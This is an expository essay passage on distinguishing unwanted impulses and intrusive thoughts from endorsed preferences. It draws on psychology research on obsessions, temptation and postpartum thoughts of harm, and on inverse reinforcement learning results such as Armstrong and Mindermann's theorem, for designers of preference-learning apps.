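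The patients' thoughts lasted longer, came more often and were more intense, and the patients found them less acceptable and harder to dismiss. Krans and colleagues add that Salkovskis and Harrison later replicated these results and also found that people's discomfort depended on how easily they could dismiss the thought, not on whether it took the form of a thought or an impulse. The discomfort finding therefore gives builders of preference-learning systems no support for assuming that an urge to do something is closer to a real wish than a mental image of doing it.

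Radomsky, Alcolado and colleagues (2014) interviewed 777 university students in 13 countries for *Part 1—You can run but you can't hide*, and found that 93.6% had experienced at least one intrusive thought, image or impulse in the previous three months. The most common intrusions were doubts, such as whether one has locked the door, and the least common were repugnant ones, including sexual and blasphemous thoughts, so the finding does not mean that nearly everyone has thoughts as upsetting as the parent's. It also may not generalize beyond students.

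Spontaneous thoughts are not always unwanted. Krans and colleagues asked 70 people, nearly all of them students, about anything that had come to mind spontaneously in the past month. About two-thirds of the thoughts they described were memories, and the rest included daydreams and imagined disasters. The paper also reviews earlier diary research, which found that spontaneous memories were more often positive than negative. A system that treated every spontaneous thought as noise would discard the viewer's sudden idea of phoning an old friend.

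### Temptation in daily life

Hofmann and colleagues gave handheld devices to 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students. The devices beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, people reported whether they had felt a desire in the last half hour, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it, and how much it conflicted with their goals.

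Participants described 7,827 desires. They were having a desire on half of the occasions when they responded. Food accounted for 28% of the desires, sleep for 10% and media for 8%. The average strength was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 7, and participants rated 6% of the desires "irresistible". Most of the desires caused no problem.

*Yielding to temptation*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, summarises the same research group's findings that about a third of desires conflict with other goals and that people fail to suppress the desire in about one conflict in six. *Self-control in daily life* cites the group's estimate that people try to resist about 42% of the time.

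The strength of a desire is a poor guide to whether it is a problem. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, which analyses the same 7,827 reports, found that desires for sleep and sex were the strongest on average, while desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest, despite the reputation of both substances as addictive. Smokers may satisfy most cravings before they become intense, or may often light up out of habit and barely notice a desire. Berridge and Robinson's "wanting" can operate without a strong conscious feeling, so a low rating does not show that the "wanting" is weak.

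Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, collected 41,461 reports from 716 people, who answered up to eight short questionnaires a day for at least ten days. In 33.9% of the reports, people had experienced a self-control conflict in the past hour, a clash between what they would like to do and what they should be doing. Temptations appeared in only 7.1% of the reports. In 17.6%, people were struggling to start something they did not feel like doing, and in 9.2%, to keep going.

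The two groups' figures for temptation do not match. If people have desires half the time and a third of those desires conflict with a goal, they should report a conflicting desire about 17% of the time. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. Hofmann and colleagues asked first about any desire and then about conflict, while Wenzel and colleagues asked people directly whether they had experienced a temptation. Someone may not think of a snack as a temptation, even if they would admit that it "somewhat" conflicts with a goal.

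A large share of conflicts are about starting something, so the viewer may hardly be tempted by the clips and may instead be put off by the effort of opening the lesson at the end of a long day. A score fitted to their choices shows only the difference between the two options, so it can't distinguish strong attraction to the clips from strong reluctance to start the lesson, even though the remedies differ. An app could respond to reluctance by offering a five-minute lesson, without hiding any clips.

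We also can't tell from a conflict which side the person endorses. Academic goals were at stake in 54% of the conflicts about starting and 73% of those about continuing. What a student "should" be doing may reflect a parent's ambitions or a course requirement. A person's sense of what they should do can also be mistaken, as Huck Finn's conscience was.

People may also feel good while acting against their goals. Wenzel, Friese and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies with 559 participants and 32,049 reports in *Beyond Resistance*. Acting on a desire was associated with a better mood at that moment, even when the desire conflicted a lot with the person's goals, although the link was weaker then (a coefficient of 0.08, compared with 0.12 when there was little conflict). Looking cheerful in front of a screen at one in the morning is therefore weak evidence that the viewer endorses being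 there.

The same reanalysis is evidence against treating indulgence as a sign of weak self-control. People who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported weaker conflicts. They were not significantly less likely to act on desires that conflicted with their goals, but they were more likely to act on desires without such a conflict. This increase was clear in two of the four datasets and too weak in the other two to rule out chance. If it is real, people with high self-control may indulge often because they choose times when it does no harm.

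### Intrusive thoughts and rehearsed fantasies

Thoughts of violence are harder to classify, because one person may dread a thought that another enjoys. Psychologists usually study intrusive thoughts of harm in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and aggressive scripts (daydreams or rehearsed fantasies of hurting someone) in people with a history of violence. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, measured both in the same 412 adults, who were mostly Australian and were not patients or offenders.

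Participants reported how often they had unwanted aggressive thoughts. They also reported how often they thought about hurting or injuring other people, which the researchers used as their measure of rehearsed fantasies. A 27-item ego-dystonicity questionnaire measured how far a thought went against the person's values and sense of self. Other questionnaires covered thoughts of revenge, beliefs that support violence, attempts to control one's thoughts, and aggressive behaviour since the age of 13, which could be as minor as a temper tantrum.

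Fernandez and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how strongly each measure goes with an outcome when the others are held constant. A coefficient of 0.126 means people who scored one standard deviation higher on the measure scored 0.126 standard deviations higher on the outcome. Among the results selected here, coefficients between -0.07 and 0.07 could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Frequency of intrusive thoughts | Frequency of rehearsed fantasies | Past aggression |
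|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-dystonicity | 0.126 | −0.02 | −0.026 |
| Beliefs supporting violence | 0.064 | 0.120 | 0.137 |
| Thoughts of revenge | 0.059 | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| Attempts to control thoughts | −0.092 | −0.101 | 0.061 |
| Past aggression | −0.068 | 0.214 | – |
| Intrusive thoughts | – | 0.204 | −0.067 |
| Rehearsed fantasies | 0.255 | – | 0.263 |

The results fit what clinicians would expect. With the other measures held constant, ego-dystonicity was associated with intrusive thoughts but not with fantasies. Fantasies were associated with beliefs that support violence and with past aggression, but intrusive thoughts were not associated with either.

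The first of these findings is weaker than it looks. Fernandez and colleagues told participants to answer the ego-dystonicity questionnaire about their most upsetting intrusive thought. Participants did not rate how far their fantasies went against their values, so the study could not show whether people disown their fantasies too. The researchers also note that they did not measure ego-syntonicity, which might have shown whether people felt that the fantasies suited them.

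The questions about intrusions and fantasies also overlap, so someone horrified by a thought of stabbing a relative could truthfully report it in answer to both. In the table, the frequency of fantasies is the strongest predictor of intrusive thoughts, with twice the coefficient for ego-dystonicity. Fernandez and colleagues regard this overlap as a serious problem with the existing questionnaires.

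Before any adjustment, intrusive thoughts had a correlation of 0.142 with past aggression, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. Fantasies had a correlation of 0.426, which accounts for about 18%. The correlation for intrusive thoughts disappeared once the researchers adjusted for fantasies and the other measures. A machine that could detect only "a thought about harm" could not make that adjustment, because it could not distinguish intrusive thoughts from fantasies.

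The study also compared different people, while a preference-learning system has to sort the thoughts of one person, who may have both kinds. All the data came from questionnaires at a single time, so the aggression that fantasies "predicted" had already happened. Having such fantasies does not make someone dangerous. Fernandez and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of 72 students reported them.

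### Thoughts of harm and actual harm

*Postpartum Thoughts of Infant-Related Harm and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Fairbrother, Collardeau and colleagues, 2022) examines whether new mothers who have unwanted thoughts of harming their baby are more likely to do it. Of the 763 women in the British Columbia study, 388 provided data on this question. Among them, 44.4% reported unwanted thoughts of harming the baby on purpose.

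Of the mothers who had these thoughts, 2.6% reported behaving aggressively towards the baby, compared with 3.1% of mothers who did not have them. The rate was also no higher among mothers with obsessive-compulsive disorder (1.9%) than among those without it (3.5%).

Mothers had reasons to hide both the thoughts and the aggression, so the researchers took steps to encourage honest answers. Interviewers told participants that intrusive thoughts are normal after a birth and described intrusive thoughts of their own. The researchers asked about aggression only in the final questionnaire, and removed every link between a woman's name and her data before reading the answers. Some mothers may still have kept quiet, since the overall rate of aggression was 2.9%, compared with between 4% and 9% in other studies.

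The study was also smaller than planned. The protocol called for 1,000 mothers, which would have given a 94% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2.5% and 7.5%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that four of the 151 mothers with the thoughts had been aggressive, and the published percentages imply about six of the other 190 or so. Groups of that size gave little better than an even chance of detecting such a difference. By a rough calculation from these counts, the risk for mothers with the thoughts could be anywhere from a quarter of the other mothers' risk to nearly three times as high. The result is reassuring, but it does not prove that the risks are equal.

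The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments 2024 Clinical Practice Guideline* tells clinicians to assess such thoughts fully before deciding whether to contact child protection services. It lists intent, a lack of distress, psychosis and a high risk of suicide as signs of greater danger. A mother with postpartum psychosis may believe that an evil spirit has entered her baby and that only killing the baby will save it. A severely depressed mother who plans to kill herself may believe that her baby would suffer without her. Someone in either state needs emergency treatment and should not be alone with the child.

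Postpartum psychosis follows one or two in every thousand births. If Fairbrother and colleagues' figures apply more widely, about 440 in every thousand mothers will have unwanted thoughts of harming the baby on purpose. A system that raised an alarm whenever it detected such a thought would therefore be wrong almost every time. It would also miss some cases because, according to the guideline, parents can harm a baby on impulse, out of extreme frustration.

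### Four useful markers

Clinicians mention distress most often as the marker of an unwanted thought, but its absence does not show that someone endorses the thought. Hinuma, Ogishima and colleagues (2025), in *Classification of intrusive thought patterns*, asked 298 Japanese adults to describe a recent intrusive thought and rate it on a version of the ego-dystonicity questionnaire, which asks whether the thought seems irrational, immoral, repugnant, or revealing about the person's character. One group of 59 people gave low ratings even though their stress and obsessive-compulsive tendencies were in the middle of the range. They may simply have dismissed the thought.

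Distress also does not always mean that a person rejects the thought. The suicidal mother in the guideline's example is in despair and may still intend to act. Fernandez and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked 131 prisoners how they felt while rehearsing aggressive fantasies. The most common answer was anger, but the answers also included fear and sadness. An assessor therefore needs to know what the person is distressed about. The new parent is horrified by the idea of harming the baby, while the suicidal mother may be in despair about other things.

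Resistance is a more useful sign of an unwanted desire when the desire is a temptation, because people often try to hold back when a desire conflicts with a goal. It did not separate intrusive thoughts from fantasies in Fernandez and colleagues' study, where attempts at thought control were related almost equally to both. Resistance is also absent when people arrange their lives to avoid temptation. Someone who leaves their phone in the kitchen overnight has no need to resist it in bed, so a system that looked for signs of struggle would find none.

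Supporting beliefs are about the act rather than the thought of it. One item in the violence questionnaire reads, "There is nothing wrong with beating up someone who asks for it." People who agreed with such statements tended to report more fantasies, more aggression and more intrusive thoughts. The link with intrusive thoughts was the weakest of the three and could have been due to chance once the researchers took the other measures into account. A comparable item for the viewer would be, "An evening of clips is a perfectly good way to relax." Someone who sincerely agrees is more likely to endorse their viewing than someone who calls it a waste of time, though either might be repeating what their friends say.

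A history of acting on a thought is good evidence that the thought is more than an intrusion. It helps little in telling temptations from endorsed desires, because people can also act repeatedly on urges they don't endorse. The viewer usually picks the clips after midnight, and a person with a compulsion may have checked the lock thousands of times. A system should therefore use past actions to judge whether someone wants something, and use conflict, resistance and beliefs to judge whether they endorse wanting it.

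Each marker is weak by itself, and in Fernandez and colleagues' study, all the measures together explained 23% of the variation in intrusive thoughts and 38% in fantasies. This is enough to guide a conversation with someone, but not to classify their thoughts without asking them.

### Why repetition does not show endorsement

A system that infers preferences from frequency will tend to treat whatever recurs as important. This works for favourite songs, but obsessions recur because people find them intolerable. In Rachman and de Silva's comparison, the patients had their thoughts more often than the non-patients did and found them less acceptable. The system would therefore rank the parent's image of harm above their holiday plans.

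Fighting a thought may also make it come back. Fernandez and colleagues cite research in which people who punished themselves for intrusive thoughts had them more often. If the punishment is part of the cause, the people who reject a thought most fiercely could have it most often, and a system that measures preference by counting thoughts would then rate them as wanting it most.

Repeated actions raise the same problem. In *Towards a computational account of egodystonia*, Lai, Hauser and Huys (2025) tried to produce the feeling of acting against one's own values or beliefs in healthy volunteers. They combined a behavioural task with questions about how people felt. Participants with more obsessive-compulsive traits reported more of this conflict. What people thought would happen if they did nothing drove the feeling, while the availability of a reward and how often they acted did not influence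 it.

This is only one experiment, with people who were not patients, but it fits the way compulsions work. Someone who checks the stove ten times keeps checking because stopping feels dangerous. The experiment also suggests that designers could ask users what they think would happen if they didn't act on an urge. A viewer who opens an app to see something funny would answer differently from one who opens it because they dread having missed a message, even if both open it fifty times a day.

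### Thought-action fusion

Some people believe that having a thought is much like acting on it, which psychologists call thought-action fusion. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that thinking about hurting loved ones is the same as hurting them. The belief has a moral form, in which a bad thought is as wrong as a bad deed, and a predictive form, in which thinking about something makes it more likely to happen.

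A naive preference learner would mistakenly treat a person's thought about an action as evidence that they want to do it, and so raise its estimate that they will.

The figures from Fairbrother and colleagues show how little it should learn. About 2.9% of the mothers had been aggressive. Going by the reconstructed counts, roughly 40% of the aggressive mothers had reported unwanted thoughts of intentional harm, and so had roughly 45% of the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds of aggression by the ratio of these two figures:

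0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.9

Learning that a mother has the thoughts therefore lowers the estimate slightly, from 2.9% to about 2.6%. The data include only ten aggressive mothers, so the true ratio could be well above or below 1, but they don't justify treating the thought as a desire. A rehearsed fantasy of revenge would be different, because such fantasies were associated with past aggression in the Australian study.

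People in authority have made the same mistake. Fairbrother told Medical Xpress that she knew of people with postpartum obsessive-compulsive disorder who had lost custody of their child because those responsible did not understand the condition.

Software that made this mistake might also pass it on to its users. According to the theory Radomsky and colleagues set out to examine, intrusive thoughts are harmless until people misinterpret them or try too hard to control them. A parent who concludes "I must be dangerous" becomes more anxious and watches for the thought, which makes it harder to dismiss. If the theory is right, an app that responded to the parent's image with a warning about violence could confirm the belief that turns an ordinary intrusion into an obsession.

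### When people come to see a disowned thought as their own

Fernandez and colleagues describe research by Purdon and colleagues (2007) in which people who first experienced an intrusive thought as alien sometimes made it part of their self-image and came to see it as ego-syntonic.

One possible route is fear about one's own character. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder come to suspect that they are immoral or insane because they have unwanted thoughts. Fernandez and colleagues found that people with more of this fear also had more intrusive thoughts, but the link disappeared when they accounted for the other measures, so this fear's role is uncertain.

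This is a problem for any system that relies on a person's later judgement. Suppose the new parent says in the first week that the image is horrible and has nothing to do with them, and a year later says wearily, "I suppose that's the kind of person I am." A system that kept only the latest answer would record that the parent now accepts the thought as their own. But the parent has formed a new belief about what the thought means without acquiring any wish to harm the child, and the evidence from new mothers gives little support to that belief.

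The later answer can also be the better one. Gay people who stopped believing they were ill gave up an unfounded belief, whereas the parent has adopted one. To tell such cases apart, a system would need to keep the earlier answers and ask what changed the person's mind. It should also ask the parent separately whether they want to act on the thought, because people can see a thought as part of themselves without wanting to act on it.

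## Why choices alone cannot separate impulse from preference

Psychologists learn whether an urge is unwanted mainly by asking people. Developers would often rather infer this from the choices they already record. The most ambitious way to do so is inverse reinforcement learning, and a theorem about it explains why choices alone are not enough, however many are recorded.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

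In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a number for each outcome, and a computer learns by trial and error how to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of the inverse method. Researchers fitted a model to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

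The method needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. The usual one is that people choose better options more often, with some noise:

P(action) ∝ exp(Q(action))

Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action, including reward from its later consequences. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry rule with Q in place of the scores, so calculating the late-night score of +1.39 for the clips was a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning.

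A reward that fits someone's choices well is only weak evidence of what they prefer. Rawat and Rust point out that a perfect fit is always possible if the reward for each option is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. For the viewer, this gives ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the clips and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the lesson, a difference of 1.39 again. Suppose somebody opens the app every night only because their alarm clock is in it. This reward would count opening the app as something they like, and would wrongly predict that they keep opening it after the alarm moves to the phone's home screen.

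Watching people in a changed setting can fix this kind of mistake. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that people pursue their goals rationally, apart from noise.

### One evening, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the assumption of rationality. They describe a person as a reward R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is the procedure, however flawed, that turns wants into actions. Applying the planner to the reward produces the person's behaviour, π:

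p(R) = π

An observer sees only an agent's behaviour, π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. For example, one such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose that every night at ten, the late-night viewer sets an alarm for midnight to remind them to go to bed. When it rings, they dismiss it and watch clips instead. The table shows four explanations for this behavior. In each, not setting the alarm has a reward of 0.

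| What the viewer wants | Setting the alarm | Clips at midnight | Sleep at midnight | How the viewer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clips | 1 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| The opposite of what they do | −1 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit |
| Sleep, but they give in at night | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Gives half weight to anything that is not immediate |

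Most people would choose the bottom row. At ten, both the clips and the sleep are in the future, so they are worth 0.3 and 0.5, and the viewer sets the alarm to protect the sleep. At midnight, the clips are immediate and count in full, so they are worth 0.6, while the sleep is still worth 0.5 because its benefit arrives in the morning.

The other rows follow recipes from Armstrong and Mindermann's paper that work for any behaviour. The alarm also fits the top row if the viewer likes setting alarms at ten and watching clips at midnight, so it doesn't prove that the viewer wants to sleep.

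Each row calls for a different app. If the viewer wants the clips, the app should supply more of them. If they want the opposite of what they do, it should remove both the clips and the alarm. If they want nothing, it doesn't matter what the app does, and if they are giving in, a more persistent alarm might help. Not knowing which row is correct can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a system does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

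### Why more nights do not help

All four explanations predict the viewer's choices with certainty, so each night Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between any two of them by 1. After a thousand nights, the odds have not changed.

Recording the viewer in more situations doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there are no more choices to observe.

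In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for people who misjudge their own experiences. In their model, a person repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail, and learns from the results. Suppose a video channel really pleases someone 40% of the time, but they mistake half of their disappointments for successes. The channel will seem to please them 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. They will behave exactly like an unbiased person whom the channel does please 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which of the two it is.

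Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can sometimes detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. But the test depends on assuming that the person is one of two known types, and it can fail for biases that don't depend on the person's beliefs. It also wasn't designed for temptation, and an app that used it would have to show people bad videos on purpose.

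### Why simplicity does not help

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward and the planner. With a few more lines that apply the planner to the reward, any such program also produces the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.

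The top three rows of the table are about that short, because each is the behaviour plus a few lines. The top row, for example, amounts to "give a reward of 1 to whatever the viewer does, and pick the highest reward". We also can't use simplicity to distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and plans against those wants, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs.

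Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer. For a real person, it would have to specify how strong every bias is in every situation, so it would be longer than it looks in the table. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. What people judge to be irrational also varies between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. The behaviour does not determine these details, so the explanation has to include them separately.

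One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, though only somebody who already knew the true explanation could design a language that expresses it in a single character. The conjecture may also matter less than it seems, because if it is false, the human explanation is about as short as the others and simplicity does not favor any of them.

The theorem matters in practice, even though no one would build an app on the assumption that viewers hate everything they watch. A system that treats watching as preference roughly assumes the top row, in which the viewer simply wants the clips, and the viewer's choices will never contradict that assumption.

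### Assuming a particular bias

One way around the theorem is to assume in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who value a reward d steps away at 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures their impatience. Some are naive and do not foresee that they will change their minds, while others are sophisticated and plan around it. In a simulated neighbourhood, a naive person heading for a vegetarian cafe passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated person with similar tastes takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

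Evans and colleagues then gave their program three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and once took the long way round to the cafe. The program assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe, whereas a model that allowed only for noise inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was seven points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The example still shows that a single detour can outweigh two visits to the doughnut shop, provided that the program already includes a model of temptation.

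A wrong theory of a person's biases can make inferences about their preferences worse. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that assumed impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, when they misjudged how long the work would take.

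*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that when people discount the future hyperbolically, their behaviour generally does not reveal enough to identify the best policy for them, even to an observer who knows the discounting formula. In the paper's example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit is worth 30. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. Joining with a plan to exercise is therefore worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive person, who expects to follow the plan, joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

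The same behaviour would fit somebody who likes having a membership (+1), dislikes exercise (−1.5) and gets little benefit from it later (+1). Joining is also worth 1 to this person, and exercising is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. Both people join and then skip the workout, and the differences in value between their options are the same, so even noisy choices would look alike. But without discounting, the workout would leave the reluctant athlete 14 points better off and the second person half a point worse off, so an app that sent reminders to exercise would help only the athlete.

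Recent work has refined this approach, but it still depends on assumptions. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) recommends basing the analysis on preference reversals, and notes that economists already treat demand for commitment devices as evidence that people foresee their own impatience. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the goal, no number of demonstrations removes the resulting error.

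*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts how rational the system assumes each piece of feedback to be. In the Bradley-Terry rule, this means multiplying the difference in scores by a number, β, which is smaller for less reliable choices. With β = 1 for both the viewer's 100 late-night choices and 100 next-day answers, the clips score 0.20 higher than the lesson. Reducing β to 0.2 for the late-night choices alone makes the clips score 0.55 lower than the lesson. But β can only weaken the late-night evidence, which on its own would still put the clips ahead at any β above zero. The lesson scores higher only because the next-day answers favor it and the builder has chosen to trust them more.

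*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) goes further by estimating preferences and several decision flaws at the same time. Its model allows for discounting, looking only one step ahead, inconsistent choice, repeating the previous action, and occasional lapses. The repetition term resembles the habit explanation of the viewer's evening, and looking only one step ahead is close to giving in at night.

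The subjects were language models playing games about shared resources, told to care about things like their own payoff or the environment. Abels and colleagues' model predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game had some success in the others. The inferred preferences also broadly matched the instructions, which is useful evidence that the method can recover real priorities, though nobody has comparable instructions for a human viewer. The theorem still applies to the method, because Abels and colleagues chose the list of possible flaws themselves, and none of the five would make an agent seek the worst outcome.

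### Learning the bias from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's flaws from data instead of assuming them. They simulated several kinds of flawed agent moving around small grids, including impatient, short-sighted and overconfident ones, and trained a neural network to imitate how the agents planned. They had to assume that an agent plans the same way in similar situations. They also had to assume either that the researchers know what the agent wants in some of the tasks or that the agent is close to rational, and they tried each option.

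They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goal.

| What the method assumes | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Agents are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Agents are rational apart from noise | 79.7% |
| Goals are known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Agents are close to rational, with flaws to be learned | 86.4% |
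| Only that agents plan consistently | 2.6% |

The bottom row shows that the theorem describes a practical problem. The version without a nearly rational starting point inferred goals that were almost worthless, yet it predicted the agents' moves better than the others. For the rational agent, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. A builder who judged the two by how well they predicted clicks would pick the one that was worse at inferring goals.

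Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network planned poorly. With an exact model of the rational agent, the share of reward rose from about 87% to 98%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from poor planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, largely removed that drawback. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples in which they knew both, instead of learning how agents plan and then working backwards. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test for every kind of agent. In a simulated robot task, it learned what to do with an object from gestures that only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the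 true ones. Behaviour could even be systematically wrong, as long as it still identified the goal consistently.

However, the network needs training examples of behaviour with known rewards, and that behaviour must be of the same kind as the behaviour it will later interpret. Nobody has a dataset of late-night viewing labelled with what each viewer really wanted. A researcher could set a known goal by paying volunteers to find a particular clip, but people doing a paid task in a laboratory may not make the same mistakes they make alone in bed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. People also change, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning human flaws assumes that behaviour follows a fixed pattern. A viewer who gradually learns how short nights affect them would violate that assumption.

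### Deciding what regret means

People judge each other's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions.

*Normative assumptions*, a forum post about the same problem, proposes assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about what a person wants. In its example, someone is given either a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword but unhappy if they get the phone. Under this assumption, they prefer the sword. But it is still possible that they wanted to lie about their preference and bungled the lie.

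Suppose the viewer says in the morning, "I wish I'd gone to bed, but I'm glad I set the alarm." Without a normative assumption, this is just more behaviour, and a viewer who wants the clips may also enjoy saying such things. Now assume that people regret what was worse for them and are glad of what was better. The regret then rules out the viewer who wants the clips and the one who wants nothing. The viewer who wants the opposite of what they do also prefers sleep, so the regret fits them, but being glad of the alarm does not. Both remarks fit a viewer who prefers sleep but gives in at night.

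The assumption lets an app infer what a viewer wants, but not why the viewer acts against it. Someone who wants to sleep but watches clips purely out of habit could say the same thing in the morning as someone who found the clips tempting. The app would know that this viewer prefers to sleep, but not whether to make the clips less tempting or to interrupt the routine.

Regret is also an imperfect guide to goals. *Normative assumptions* points out that a person may hide their disappointment from a relative who just gave them a present, and a commenter on the post imagines someone who regrets every choice they make. Huck Finn expected to feel bad whether or not he turned Jim in, and a gay man in 1980 might have regretted a relationship because of stigma. An assumption that regret reveals goals therefore has to specify when it applies. The post suggests asking people which of their regrets are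 genuine, but this also assumes that they answer correctly.

There is some independent reason to look for such signals in cases like the viewer's. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) observes that people with self-control problems tend to notice that their behaviour conflicts with their long-term goals, and usually want to stop. Asking the viewer the next day might reveal this, whereas a record of choices alone would not.

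A builder therefore has to add a second kind of signal, such as next-day answers, and write down the assumption that links it to endorsement. Models that pair choices with ratings or return visits need such an assumption too. For the viewer, the assumption might be: "If someone says after a normal night's sleep that they would rather have stopped, count the extra viewing as unendorsed, unless they also report pressure or shame." Click records cannot show that this rule is right, so the builder should publish it where users can object.

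## Choosing behavioural signals: speed, setting, hesitation and self-restraint

Besides asking a next-day question, an app can add to its record of choices with data it already logs: when someone picked an option, how long they took, whether they backed out, and sometimes whether they tried to stop themselves from picking it. Each of these signals can help separate an impulse from an endorsed preference, but only with an assumption about what the signal means, and researchers have made opposite assumptions about speed.

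### Settings that encourage automatic choices

An automatic choice is one a person makes quickly and with little deliberation, as when scrolling. Some settings produce many such choices, so the setting is evidence of how much thought went into a click.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, studied this through prejudice, because people often favour their own group more in snap decisions than in slow ones. They model a user who scrolls past posts by members of their own group and of an out-group, such as people of another race. The probability that the user clicks on post s is

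P(click on s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(s) × (1 − b_f × g_s)))

Here u(s) is how much the user values the post, and g_s is 1 if the post comes from the out-group and 0 otherwise. The bias, b_f, is larger in fast settings (f = 1) than in slow ones (f = 0).

Suppose a post is worth 1 to the user, and the bias is 0.5 in a fast setting and 0.1 in a slow one. The user clicks on 73% of such posts from their own group in either setting. They click on 71% of equally valued out-group posts in the slow setting but only 62% in the fast one. A system that learned from the fast clicks would value the out-group posts at 0.5 instead of 1. The formula is only a sketch, since it also implies that bias makes people click more on out-group posts they dislike. But a similar term could describe the late-night viewer, with g marking short clips and a bias that inflates their value.

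To test the idea, Agan and colleagues asked people online to choose four films from a list of 42, and promised them a link to watch one. Each film came with a real review and a randomly assigned recommender's name that suggested a race and gender. The researchers told half of the participants that they had only five minutes and showed them a clock that counted down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had 15 minutes, which was plenty, and showed them a clock that counted in minutes.

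The first experiment had 981 participants, roughly representative of the United States by race, and the second had 753 white men. For each experiment, the researchers trained one recommender on 70% of the rushed participants and another on 70% of the unhurried ones. Both recommenders then ranked films for the same remaining participants.

| Experiment and setting | Own-group lead in people's choices (percentage points) | Own-group lead in the recommender's ranking (places) |
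|---|---|---|
| First, unhurried | 1.4 | about 1 |
| First, rushed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Second, unhurried | 0.8 (could be chance) | 1.9 |
| Second, rushed | 0.5 (could be chance) | 3.3 |

The first experiment fits the theory well. People chose about 18% of the films that out-group members recommended, so a three-point lead is substantial. Of the two recommenders, the one trained on rushed choices was more biased.

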